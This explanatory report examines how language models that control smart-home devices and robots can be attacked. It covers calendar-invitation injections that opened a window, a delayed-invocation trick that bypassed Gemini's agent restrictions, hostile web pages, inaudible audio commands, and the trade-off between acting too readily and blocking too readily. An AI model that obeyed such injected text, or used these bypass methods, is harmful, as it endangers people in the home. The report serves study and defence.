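# Security risks when language models control home devices and hobby robots

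## How a language model comes to operate a lamp, a lock or a motor

In a smart home, software can control lights, heating, blinds and locks over a network. People used to control that software through phone apps, timers and voice assistants that accepted only a fixed list of commands. Some now use a language model, a program that produces text and is trained on text and often on images and sound. In Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, language models could at first only hold a conversation. The June 2024 release also let models from Google and OpenAI operate devices, according to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024). Hobbyists connect the same kind of model to small robots.

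An assistant is a product or home-built system in which a language model answers a user and can act for that user. The security problem arises because the model may also read email, calendar entries, web pages and overheard speech, all of which strangers can shape. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to show that a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to open a window and start a boiler. The path from text to device is easiest to see by following a harmless request, "turn on the hall light", from the microphone to the lamp.

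### From the request to the lamp

Home Assistant is a convenient example because its developers document how each stage works. *Assist pipelines* lists the stages in order: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition (working out what the user wants) and text to speech. A small microphone unit waits for the wake word and then passes on the sound that follows. The speech-to-text engine turns that sound into text, and the rest of the system works only from the text and a tag for the unit that picked it up. The speaker's tone and any clue to who was speaking are lost. Typed requests enter the pipeline after speech to text.

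In the default setup, this request never reaches a language model. A simpler program first compares each request with a list of known commands and sends the model only those it cannot match. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" as an example of a remark that needs a model. In this example, the owner has chosen to send everything to the model.

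The software now assembles the context, which is all the text, images and sound a model receives before producing its next output. Home Assistant's *Ollama* page describes the context for a local model, one that runs on a computer in the house. It includes the owner's written instructions, the devices the owner has made available to the assistant and, by default, up to 20 messages from the conversation so far. The page recommends making fewer than 25 devices and controls available to a local model, and warns that smaller models make more mistakes.

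The context also holds a list of tools. Each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a set of fields to fill in. The model selects a tool by relating the request to the description. Owners can add tools by writing scripts. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* calls the description the most important step, since without it the model cannot determine what the script does or when to use it. Ordinary text therefore helps control the devices, which becomes important when the context also includes text written by other people.

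What the model produces next is a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Built from the fields in Home Assistant's developer documentation, with an invented identifier, a call for the hall light looks like this:

```
{
  "tool_name": "HassTurnOn",
  "tool_args": { "name": "Hall Light" },
  "id": "call-0001"
}
```

According to Home Assistant's *Built-in intents*, the model could also have specified an area, a floor, a kind of device or a narrower device class, so one call can cover every light in the kitchen. `HassTurnOn` also opens "covers", Home Assistant's word for things like curtains, windows and garage doors. Covers used to have a separate command for opening, but Home Assistant now directs developers to `HassTurnOn` instead. A call that opens the garage door may therefore differ from one that turns on the hall light only in the name of the device.

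Ordinary code then checks the arguments against the form the tool requires, looks up the device, and refuses if the owner has not exposed it. If the checks pass, the code runs the command and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. The sample code in the developer documentation allows ten rounds. These checks cover form and permission, but they cannot establish whether the person in the hall wanted the light on.

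The command then travels to the actuator, the part that changes something physical, such as a relay in a lamp, a motor in a blind or a bolt in a lock. Some devices receive commands through the manufacturer's servers. For those, according to Google's *Intents*, Google Assistant sends the manufacturer a short structured message with the user's access token. The token identifies an account, but the manufacturer cannot tell from it whether the account's owner spoke or something the assistant had read triggered the request.

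Finally, the model turns the result into a sentence, and a speech engine reads it aloud. The model generates this sentence, so it can be wrong. Home Assistant advises script writers to return an explicit result so that the model does not make up a response or mistake a missing result for a failure. Hearing "The hall light is on" is decent evidence that the lamp is lit, but looking at the lamp is more reliable.

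### Orchestration and memory

Larger assistants divide the work among specialised agents. In Gemini, as Nassi and colleagues describe it, one language model acts as an orchestrator that breaks a request into tasks and hands each to an agent, such as those for the calendar, mail and the home. Each agent has its own tools. If a user asked Gemini to read out tomorrow's appointments and turn on the hall light, the orchestrator would call the calendar agent and then the home agent. Google restricted this arrangement so that only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private, so the orchestrator receives only its output.

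Because Google separated the tools from one another, the calendar agent cannot control a lamp. But its output includes appointment titles, which other people may have written, and those titles enter the context of a model that can start the home agent.

Assistants also keep text over time. Short-term context is the current conversation. In Home Assistant, for example, a user can say "Add milk to my shopping list" and then "Add rice", and the model puts rice on the same list because the earlier command is in its context. Long-term memory carries over into later sessions. In Gemini's case, it consists of facts the user has saved and material from the user's files, mail and meetings. Earlier text affects how the model responds to later text, whether or not the user wrote the earlier text.

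Language models in the home can also receive text from a growing number of sources. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Home Assistant's users can use it to attach news feeds, to-do lists or a record catalogue, and to give outside AI programs access to their home's controls. A news feed brings in untrusted content, meaning anything in the model's context that neither the user nor the system's builder wrote.

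### When the actuator drives a robot

A language model controls a robot vacuum in Home Assistant much as it controls a lamp, by sending simple commands. It can tell the vacuum to start or return to its base, and the vacuum's own navigation software steers. In a hobby robot, the model often controls movement more directly. One program describes sensor readings in text, such as "obstacle 40 centimetres ahead", or passes along a camera image, and the model responds with a movement. Another program converts that response into wheel speeds or joint angles, frequently through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), widely used open-source software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. The process then repeats with new sensor readings.

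Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, used the same cycle of reasoning, acting and observing for agents that run a house. A lamp usually needs only one call, but a robot needs a series of them, each based on a description of a room that has changed since the previous call. A wrong description causes a wrong movement.

Delay adds to the risk when a model controls a motor. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model took 4.9 seconds to process 16 frames of video on a data-centre graphics processor. A robot moving at 30 centimetres a second would roll about a metre and a half in that time. Robots can use smaller models and fewer images to reduce the delay, but ordinary code needs to handle any stop that must happen within a fraction of a second.

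### One stream for instructions and data

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its user or builder did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the model by typing or speaking the input, perhaps to get past limits the builder set. In indirect prompt injection, the input arrives in content the model reads on behalf of the user, who is the victim. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will read it.

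Engineers have seen this underlying fault before, in telephone networks and databases. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The programmer sends the command and the user's text separately, and the database never treats the text as a command.

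A language model receives instructions and data together as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C argues that because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Builders label which parts of the text come from the system's maker, the user or a tool, and train models to give them priority in that order. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow these labels by measuring, from a model's internal activity, which source it attributed each passage to. The attribution depended largely on style, and text that read like a user's message registered as the user's even when it was labelled as a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share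 of test runs in which the system did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Those tests involved files, not physical devices. Plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. This resistance to familiar attacks seems to come more from recognising a known pattern than from reliably telling who wrote what, and an owner cannot count on it against a new kind of attack.

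Older voice assistants fail differently from those that use language models. Home Assistant's fixed-command program understands only sentences that fit its templates, and Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* warns that a small change of wording can stop a sentence from matching. This rigidity irritates users, but it also protects them from commands hidden in text. If such a program reads an appointment's title aloud, it passes the title to the speech engine as a string of characters and cannot treat it as a command. The rigidity does not protect users from a stranger's spoken commands, because Home Assistant's microphone units are not signed in to anyone's account and cannot tell who is speaking, and the fixed program accepts sentences such as "open the main door". Anyone within earshot could already give an order, and a language model extends that ability to anyone whose writing the assistant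 reads.

David C advises treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and assuming that the worst outcome is the same as giving an attacker direct use of the model's tools. An owner can apply this advice at home by imagining a stranger operating each device exposed to the model. That risk is easily acceptable for a hall lamp, but probably not for a garage door.

### What physical control adds

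An assistant that leaks an email harms the account holder and their correspondents, but one that opens a ground-floor window at night affects everyone asleep in the building, including children, lodgers and guests who never chose the system and may not know it exists. Even without an attacker, people who share a home want different things from the system. Zhang and colleagues included such a conflict in their test set and decided that the system should either do nothing or ask.

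Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. Nassi and colleagues used several scales to rate the attacks they had demonstrated. They rated opening a window as a minor disruption to daily life, because anyone can shut it, but as a severe safety risk, because a burglar might get in first, and a critical privacy risk, because someone could photograph the people inside. They rated switching on a boiler or the lights as a moderate safety risk, with a small financial loss if the owner was away and took days to notice. The top safety rating was for threats to life, such as the hijacking of a moving car. These ratings are the researchers' judgements of what could follow, and no household suffered these harms.

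Nassi and colleagues list the likely attackers as burglars, marketers, co-workers, private detectives, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where someone is. They estimate that an attack takes a laptop, the computing skills of a graduate and the victim's email address. Google Calendar can hold back invitations from unknown senders, but this doesn't stop an attacker the victim already knows, such as a former friend.

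A former partner is the hardest case because they may know the names of the devices and the hours when the house is empty, may have installed the system, and may still have a working login, which would make prompt injection unnecessary. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) cites research that gathered first-hand and second-hand accounts of partner abuse through connected devices. These accounts show that people use home devices against partners, but not that anyone has done so through a language model.

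Some failures happen without an attacker. A system can wrongly treat television speech, text on a screen or a conversation between two people as a command, which Zhang and colleagues call "ambient" injection.

### Where failure can enter

| Point on the path | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Microphone | A television, a visitor or a voice outside the window counts as the user |
| Transcription | A misheard word names another device or turns "off" into "on" |
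| Context | An invitation, a web page or an old memory entry sits beside the user's sentence and changes how the model treats it |
| Choice of tool | The model selects the wrong device, adds an action nobody wanted or follows an injected instruction |
| Check and execution | The call has the right form and the owner has exposed the device, so the software runs it |
| Actuator | A door opens or a robot moves near people who had no warning |
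| Reply | The model reports something that did not happen, or leaves out something that did |

The best place to stop a bad call is between the model's output and the actuator, because ordinary software runs there and applies its rules however a request is worded. It can block access to a device entirely or require confirmation, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. The builder decides how much to block. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez bypassed Home Assistant's standard interface for language models because it ruled out administrative tasks, and wrote their own tools to give their agents more freedom. They also gave the agents a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time, and they connected no critical devices.

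## Hostile instructions in invitations, messages and web search results

A calendar invitation is the best-documented way for a stranger to control devices in someone's home by sending text. In a study published in August 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested three Google products that run on Gemini: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The products have different tools, and Google Home was available through the mobile application, so every test that operated a device in a flat went through a phone.

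In the study, the attacker only sends the victim an email, an invitation or a shared document. The attack takes effect when the victim asks the assistant about mail, meetings or files. Because most people check these several times a day, the researchers describe the attack as needing half a click.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

Nassi and colleagues grouped their scenarios by how far the injected text reaches. The ratings in the table are their own.

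| Class | What the injected text does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's replies in the current conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Enters what the assistant stores for later sessions | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the tools of the agent that read it | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
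| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different agent | Opening a window (critical), starting a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Starts another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm from one victim's contacts to the next (critical) |

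In the abstract, the researchers count all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but three rest on argument or on someone else's work. They did not rerun the disinformation scenario, because Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already planted false entries in Gemini's memory. They reasoned that a phishing link would appear just as the link in their spam test had. They say an attacker could build the worm from the email test. The nine outcomes that Nassi, Cohen and Yair list on the study's website do not include these three.

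All three physical outcomes are on the list, and the researchers recorded them on video. The written record is weakest for the lights because the paper's appendix repeats the window's injected text where the text for the lights should be. The evidence for the lights is therefore the video and its stills.

### From the invitation to the window

The injected text was in the invitation's title. When the user asked Gemini for upcoming events, the orchestrator started the calendar agent, which returned the titles, including the hostile one. No device acted yet, because the text instructed the model to wait for an ordinary, polite reply from the user before using the home agent. When the user sent such a reply, the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the window. Other invitations started the boiler and switched the lights in the same way.

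This is delayed tool invocation, in which a hidden instruction takes effect only after a later, innocent reply from the user. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report from the security company where Yair works, Rehberger published the technique first. The researchers needed it because Google already prevented an injection from immediately starting an unrelated agent. The delay gets round that restriction because a new message from the user starts a new round of planning, in which the orchestrator is supposed to choose agents. The orchestrator then has a genuine user message to act on, but text left over from the previous round misrepresents what that message means.

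The attack worked without breaking Google's separation between agents. The calendar agent passed the hostile title to the orchestrator as part of its ordinary output, and the orchestrator can start every agent, so the calendar agent and the home agent did not need to reach each other.

The system mistook an event title for a statement of what the user wanted, and then mistook a polite remark for permission to open a window.

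When Google brought home controls to the Gemini app on Android in 2024, it excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2024). Users had to use the Google Home app for those actions, but could control lights, climate and window coverings through Gemini. This exclusion may be one reason why none of the published tests opened a lock or a door. It evidently did not cover the motorised window, even though a burglar could also get in that way.

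### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rate risk with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. They give each scenario an impact and a likelihood, then look up the pair in a grid. Impact is the highest of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. The window scenario's highest rating is critical, for privacy.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The researchers scored the window twice, first as they tested it and then with defences they propose.

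| Factor | As tested | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (the inner workings of the defences) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
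| Action by the user | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", which makes the risk critical if the impact is also critical. An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", which makes the risk medium with the same impact.

Both averages are close to the edge of their bands. If one factor in the first column were a point lower, the average would be 2.33, and the attack's rating would fall to "likely" and the risk to "very high". One more point in the second column would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the risk from medium to high. The scale can rank the scenarios roughly, but it is too coarse for fine distinctions between them.

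The scores are also judgements, and none of the six factors measures how often the injected text works, how many people receive such invitations or how many homes have a motorised window. "Very likely" means that an attacker would find the attack easy, not that an ordinary household is likely to experience it.

The second column is the more speculative one. It assumes five defences working together:

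- Each agent's context stays separate from the others'.
- The assistant asks the user before it runs a chain of tools or agents.
- Fixed rules check what goes into and comes out of each agent.
- The assistant restricts or confirms actions that follow the reading of outside data.
- The assistant compares its planned actions with those it would take without the outside text, and asks the user if they differ.

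The researchers did not measure how well this combination works, but reasoned that beating it would take a specialist with a cluster of processors and months to spare. That may be too optimistic. SafeBreach later used trial and error to get past the defences Google had deployed, and operated home devices again through message notifications before Google fixed that route as well. Google's defences differed from the proposed set, so this does not refute the estimate, but it suggests that persistent trial and error can sometimes work without expensive equipment.

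Nassi and colleagues write that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their text lists four scenarios as critical, two as very high and four as high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. Their table gives video streaming two rows, one for an invitation and one for an email. Counting both would make 11 of 15, or 73%, which is probably where the figure comes from. The difference is trivial. A bigger limitation is that the percentage depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to include. Without making users any safer, adding three kinds of spam rated below high risk to the 14 scenarios would lower it from 71% to 59%.

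### Disclosure and repair

Nassi and colleagues tested only on their own accounts. They reported the findings to Google on 22 February 2025, met Google staff online on 6 March and agreed to Google's request for a 90-day delay. Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) on 13 June. In a statement for the researchers' paper later that month, Google reported that it had deployed wider confirmation of sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions. All users had these defences before the researchers published.

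Tom's Hardware noted that it is unclear when between February and June the defences went live. The researchers write that the defences Google describes were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. Google checked the repair by rerunning the original injections and many variations, but it did this testing internally. Its statement also calls the techniques "theoretical", although a video shows them being used to open a window.

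Google Calendar can hold back invitations from unknown senders, which is a partial defence that does not depend on classifiers. But Google warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues suspect that the warning discourages people from using it. The setting also would not have covered every test, because the researchers started the Zoom stream with an injection in an email's subject line as well.

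### Web search and the attacker who does not know the victim

An assistant that searches the web has the same weakness, and far more people can write the text it reads. The model makes a tool call with a search query, and ordinary software runs the search, retrieves extracts or whole pages, usually simplifies them and puts the result in the context. A stranger's words are then in the context with the user's question, as the event title was. If the model can also control home devices in that conversation, those words could influence how it does so.

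*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who only needs to place content where the agent will read it. The attacker doesn't need an email address, and calendar settings don't prevent the attack. Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to use Google Maps restaurant listings and YouTube entries this way, targeting anyone who happens to ask about them, but they did not test this.

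A hostile web page can reach more people than an invitation or message, but the attacker has to get it into the search results for a question people ask. The attacker also does not know who will read the page, whether the reader's assistant controls anything at home, or whether the house is empty.

The form in which a model receives a page also affects the result. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from live web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four forms and inspected the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand.

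| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text did worst, probably because stripping a page removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. The low figures for HTML and raw responses understate the risk, because many of those pages were too long for the model, which failed before producing a usable answer.

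Small models reading plain text followed the injection 8% of the time. A home-built assistant could easily use a small model with plain text, since local models often have little room for long pages and converting them to plain text is the obvious remedy. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs across all four forms. In six runs, the model identified the hostile instruction and followed it anyway.

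Over all 5,200 runs, the rate was about 1.6%. The *Systematic Survey* cites benchmarks in which more than 60% of attacks succeeded. Much of the gap is probably because researchers design benchmark injections to defeat agents that have tools, while most injections on live pages are crude. Khodayari and colleagues also asked the models only for a summary and gave them no devices to operate, so their figures show how often a page can divert a model from its task but don't measure how often it could make a model open a window.

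Limiting which pages an assistant may open deals with part of the problem. According to SafeBreach, Gemini checks outside addresses against Google's Safe Browsing database and refuses any that the database does not recognise as safe. It also seems to refuse safe addresses with extra data attached, which makes it harder to smuggle out private information inside an address, as Nassi and colleagues did with meeting titles. But a site can fairly easily acquire a clean reputation, and that reputation is a poor guide to the text on any particular page.

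Reputable sites also carry text by many people, so trusting a site's operator does not mean that everyone who writes there can be trusted. In the main part of their survey of live pages, Khodayari and colleagues traced 81% of injections to the site's operator, 18% to outside contributors, such as people who post job adverts, and 2% to commenters. Restricting an assistant to popular sites would still reduce its exposure, since injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, although job boards and shops had raised rates even near the top of the ranking.

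### What people have found on live web pages

The injections in that experiment came from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known injection phrases, then removed tutorials and articles about injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Injections found through two services that scan for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

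None of the researchers' categories for these injections concerns a home device. The most common aim was to make programs that collect pages in bulk produce useless output. Other site owners wanted to protect personal details or copyrighted text, or to catch bots filling in forms. About 1,500 injections were meant to gain promotion, citations or good reviews. Another 157 were meant to trigger destructive computer commands, and 13 were meant to obtain secrets.

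Most of the injections (87%) were invisible to human readers. They also tend to last, since about two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

The count is a minimum. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and other languages. The archive also leaves out most social media and hostile text that sites show only to AI agents.

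Google searched the same archive for a report in April 2026 and found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with a few unsophisticated attempts at theft or vandalism. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise may be from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, published examples it had found on live sites in the same week as Google's report.

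Attackers seeking money have written more careful instructions. In March 2026 Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described a scam advert for "military" glasses whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. The company also found pages written to trigger payments or delete data. It knew of no confirmed case of such a page fooling an ad-checking system in real use.

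Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes the closest parallel to a home attack. Someone had built fake software documentation and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text on the page presented a three-dollar payment as a routine step. Zscaler, which sells security services, gave a test agent a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models tested accepted the page's claim that the task required a payment and used the tool to pay.

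Zscaler does not establish that the page deceived an agent outside the test. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received money, but the amounts were larger than the page requested and may have come from earlier scams. A second live site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and presented itself to AI agents as the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine, each under different conditions, but none did when the real site was also in the context. An assistant reading a restaurant listing will seldom have such an independent source to check against.

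### Whether anyone has attacked a household

It appears that no one has publicly demonstrated a web page or search result making an assistant operate a home device, or publicly reported a prompt injection attack, by any route, on the devices of a real household. The attacks involving windows, the boiler and lights were all demonstrations by researchers. When the first of these demonstrations made the news in August 2025, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare".

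The lack of reported attacks does not show that attacks are rare. Surveys of the web record what pages contain, but not what happened in homes where an assistant read them. Invitations, emails and messages are private, so public crawls cannot count the injections in them, and these are the routes that researchers have shown to work against home devices. If a malicious calendar invitation caused an assistant to turn on a family's boiler at noon, the family would probably blame the timer first. With a home-built assistant, there may be no company able to notice the same odd event in several homes.

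Attackers' motives are a better reason to expect few attacks through web pages. The more elaborate malicious pages found so far were made to get money, and there is little to earn from switching on a stranger's lamp. A burglar needs to open a window in a particular house, and a public web page is a poor way to target it. A former partner or quarrelsome neighbour may well want to frighten one household, but they already have an address to send an invitation to, so they don't need to publish a web page and wait.

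## Speech, broadcasts and images mistaken for the user's command

Sound can reach an assistant without anyone sending a message or publishing a web page. Before a voice assistant acts on what its microphone picks up, the system has to determine whether a person said it, whether that person was talking to the assistant, and whether that person is allowed to have what they asked for.

A correct answer to one question leaves the others open. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security research on agents that respond to sound, express this with a permission rule, P. The rule takes the speaker, the addressee, the requested operation and the circumstances, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A security failure occurs when both of these hold:

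- P(estimated speaker, estimated addressee, operation, circumstances) = 1
- P(true speaker, true addressee, operation, circumstances) = 0

By this definition, mistaking one parent for the other does no harm if both may open the garage, but mistaking a child for a parent might. The definition also assumes that the household has a rule about who may do what. Many homes have no such rule, and the device carries out commands from anyone who addresses it.

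### What wake words and voice recognition settle

A wake word is meant to show that the speaker is addressing the device. It is weak evidence, because a character on television can say it too, and once someone has said it the microphone records everyone in the room. Developers would also like to do without it. In *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024), Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models to judge from both the sound and the words whether a remark was meant for the device. They measured the equal error rate, which is the rate at the setting where a system misses genuine requests as often as it accepts stray ones. Using both sound and words cut that rate by up to 61% compared with sound alone and up to 39% compared with words alone. These are relative gains, so they do not show how often such a system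 would be wrong at home.

Speaker recognition compares a voice with stored samples. Wang and colleagues point out that recordings, synthetic speech and converted voices can reproduce the features it measures. Even a correct match shows only who is speaking. If the owner tells her sister on the phone to open a window, the voice matches but the remark was not for the assistant. If the system recognises a ten-year-old, the household must still have decided whether the child may unlock the front door. Guests have no stored sample, so the household must either refuse their commands or accept commands from unknown voices.

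The survey found separate defences for each of these problems, but few that still track who spoke, and whom they were addressing, when the final action is checked.

### Ultrasound, laser light and a speaker that commanded itself

Researchers found ways to trick voice assistants well before language models arrived in the home. *DolphinAttack* (2017) moved spoken commands to frequencies too high for people to hear, and the microphone's circuitry brought them back into the range of speech. Siri, Google Now and Alexa, among others, accepted the commands because they treated any speech signal from the microphone as something a person had said aloud. In the demonstrations, one phone placed a video call and another switched to airplane mode.

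In November 2019 a second group showed that microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at a device's microphone and varied its brightness to match a recorded command. The attack needed a clear view of the device, but it worked at up to 110 metres and through closed windows, and let them unlock front doors and open garage doors. They also found that many products did not check who was speaking, and that some that asked for a spoken PIN allowed repeated guesses.

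*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Amazon Echo would follow commands played through its own speaker as if a user had spoken them. An attacker therefore needed no separate loudspeaker, and could send the audio over Bluetooth from nearby or through an internet radio station from anywhere. The commands could operate lights and locks. By exploiting two further flaws, the researchers got the Echo to carry out commands correctly 99% of the time. In tests in three volunteers' homes, the attack usually went unnoticed.

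There is much less evidence that companies have fixed these flaws than that the attacks work. Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and several makers of locks, cars and microphones about the flaws before publishing. Amazon rated the Echo flaws as medium severity, but that rating does not show that it fixed them. A software update cannot change how a microphone already in a home responds to light or ultrasound, so protecting those devices requires detecting the false signal or limiting what voice commands can do.

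*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that a method called EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy in tests. The method relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. But ultrasonic commands can also reach a device through the table it stands on, a route studied in *SUAD* (2025). That paper assumes an attacker who can imitate the owner's voice, which would defeat speaker recognition as well.

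All of these attacks delivered a command in words. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2023) instead describes altering images and sounds so that a model writes the attacker's instruction in its reply. Because that reply stayed in the context and the model treated its own text as trustworthy, the instruction steered the rest of the conversation. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, later worked on the calendar-invitation attack that opened a window.

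### Tests on current speech models

The 2023 work covered two models, and people could notice the alterations. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended that work to 13 models that process sound directly. They disguised the alterations as the natural echo of a room and tested each clip with 100 user requests not used to make it. Average success ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. Three of the models could use tools, and the clips made them run searches, download files and send calendar entries by email.

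Chen and colleagues needed access to a model's internal workings to make an audio clip. Clips that had worked on local copies then made three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral misuse tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works because the researchers had discarded the clips that failed locally. They sent the clips as files, so the trials involved no room, loudspeaker or home device.

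In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation in a home by laying a hostile voice over a user's own request. The user has already woken the assistant, so the wake word offers no protection. They tested ten ways of disguising the voice and eight kinds of task, including smart-home control. Across 11 models, the average attack success rate was 49%.

| Model | Followed the hostile voice | Completed harmless requests with no attack | Completed harmless requests under attack |
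|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27% | 42% | 10% |

Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate of the 11 models, but it also failed most harmless requests, so much of its apparent resistance was probably an inability to recognise or follow any instructions. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, saw a similar pattern in five older models: those better at following instructions tended to resist injected audio less well. However, models that scored better on a safety test resisted it more, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. Five models are too few to separate the two effects.

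Most of Liu and colleagues' results come from simulated tools, with another language model helping to judge the outcome. When they played attacks aloud from half a metre away, the attacks succeeded on average 69% of the time from directly in front of the device and 28% from the side. In a trial with 20 volunteers from their laboratory, a commercial phone with a built-in AI assistant carried out roughly 60% of the inaudible commands. In one demonstration the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

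The researchers reported their findings to the teams behind the phone's assistant and the Qwen models, but do not say that either team confirmed or fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues reported theirs to Microsoft and Mistral. None of these companies appears to have publicly described a fix.

Liu and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if a second person seems to be saying something meaningful. It cut the success rate of inaudible commands from 82% to 34%, and did better against most other disguises. False alarms stayed at or below 1.5% against recordings of traffic, a bus, a station and a park. They rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking, as they would at a family dinner. The method also has little difference between voices to detect if the attacker replays the owner's own voice.

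### Acting too readily and refusing too readily

Every system of this kind has to trade those false alarms off against missed commands. In *Reject or Not?*, Men, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that changing a model's instructions can be enough to shift it from one error towards the other. They collected 11,913 utterances from the records of smart-home systems in China, labelled each as one to accept or reject, and had a speech model, Qwen3-Omni, judge synthetic recordings of them. Under general instructions, the model accepted 44% of the supported commands and rejected 23 of 30 remarks meant for someone else. Under revised instructions, it accepted 91% of the commands but rejected only 6 of the 30 remarks. The revision mostly made the model more likely to accept any utterance.

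Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a program rejects speech it should ignore. About 95% of the utterances should have been accepted, so a program that accepted everything would score 95%. Men and colleagues' own best method scored 96.75% on the written versions but rejected fewer than half of the remarks meant for someone else.

PromptShield Home, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, has the opposite balance. Two researchers acted out scripted scenes in a home with cameras, lights, a television and a smart speaker. In seven clips people talk to themselves or to each other, and in three the television or a screen plays or displays something resembling a command. Others pair a yoga pose with a real fall. For each clip the system had to choose whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user.

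Of the 17 scored clips, 14 required no action. The other three were two clearly spoken commands and the fall, which should have raised an alert. A program that blocked everything would therefore be right on 82% of the clips while missing both commands and the fall.

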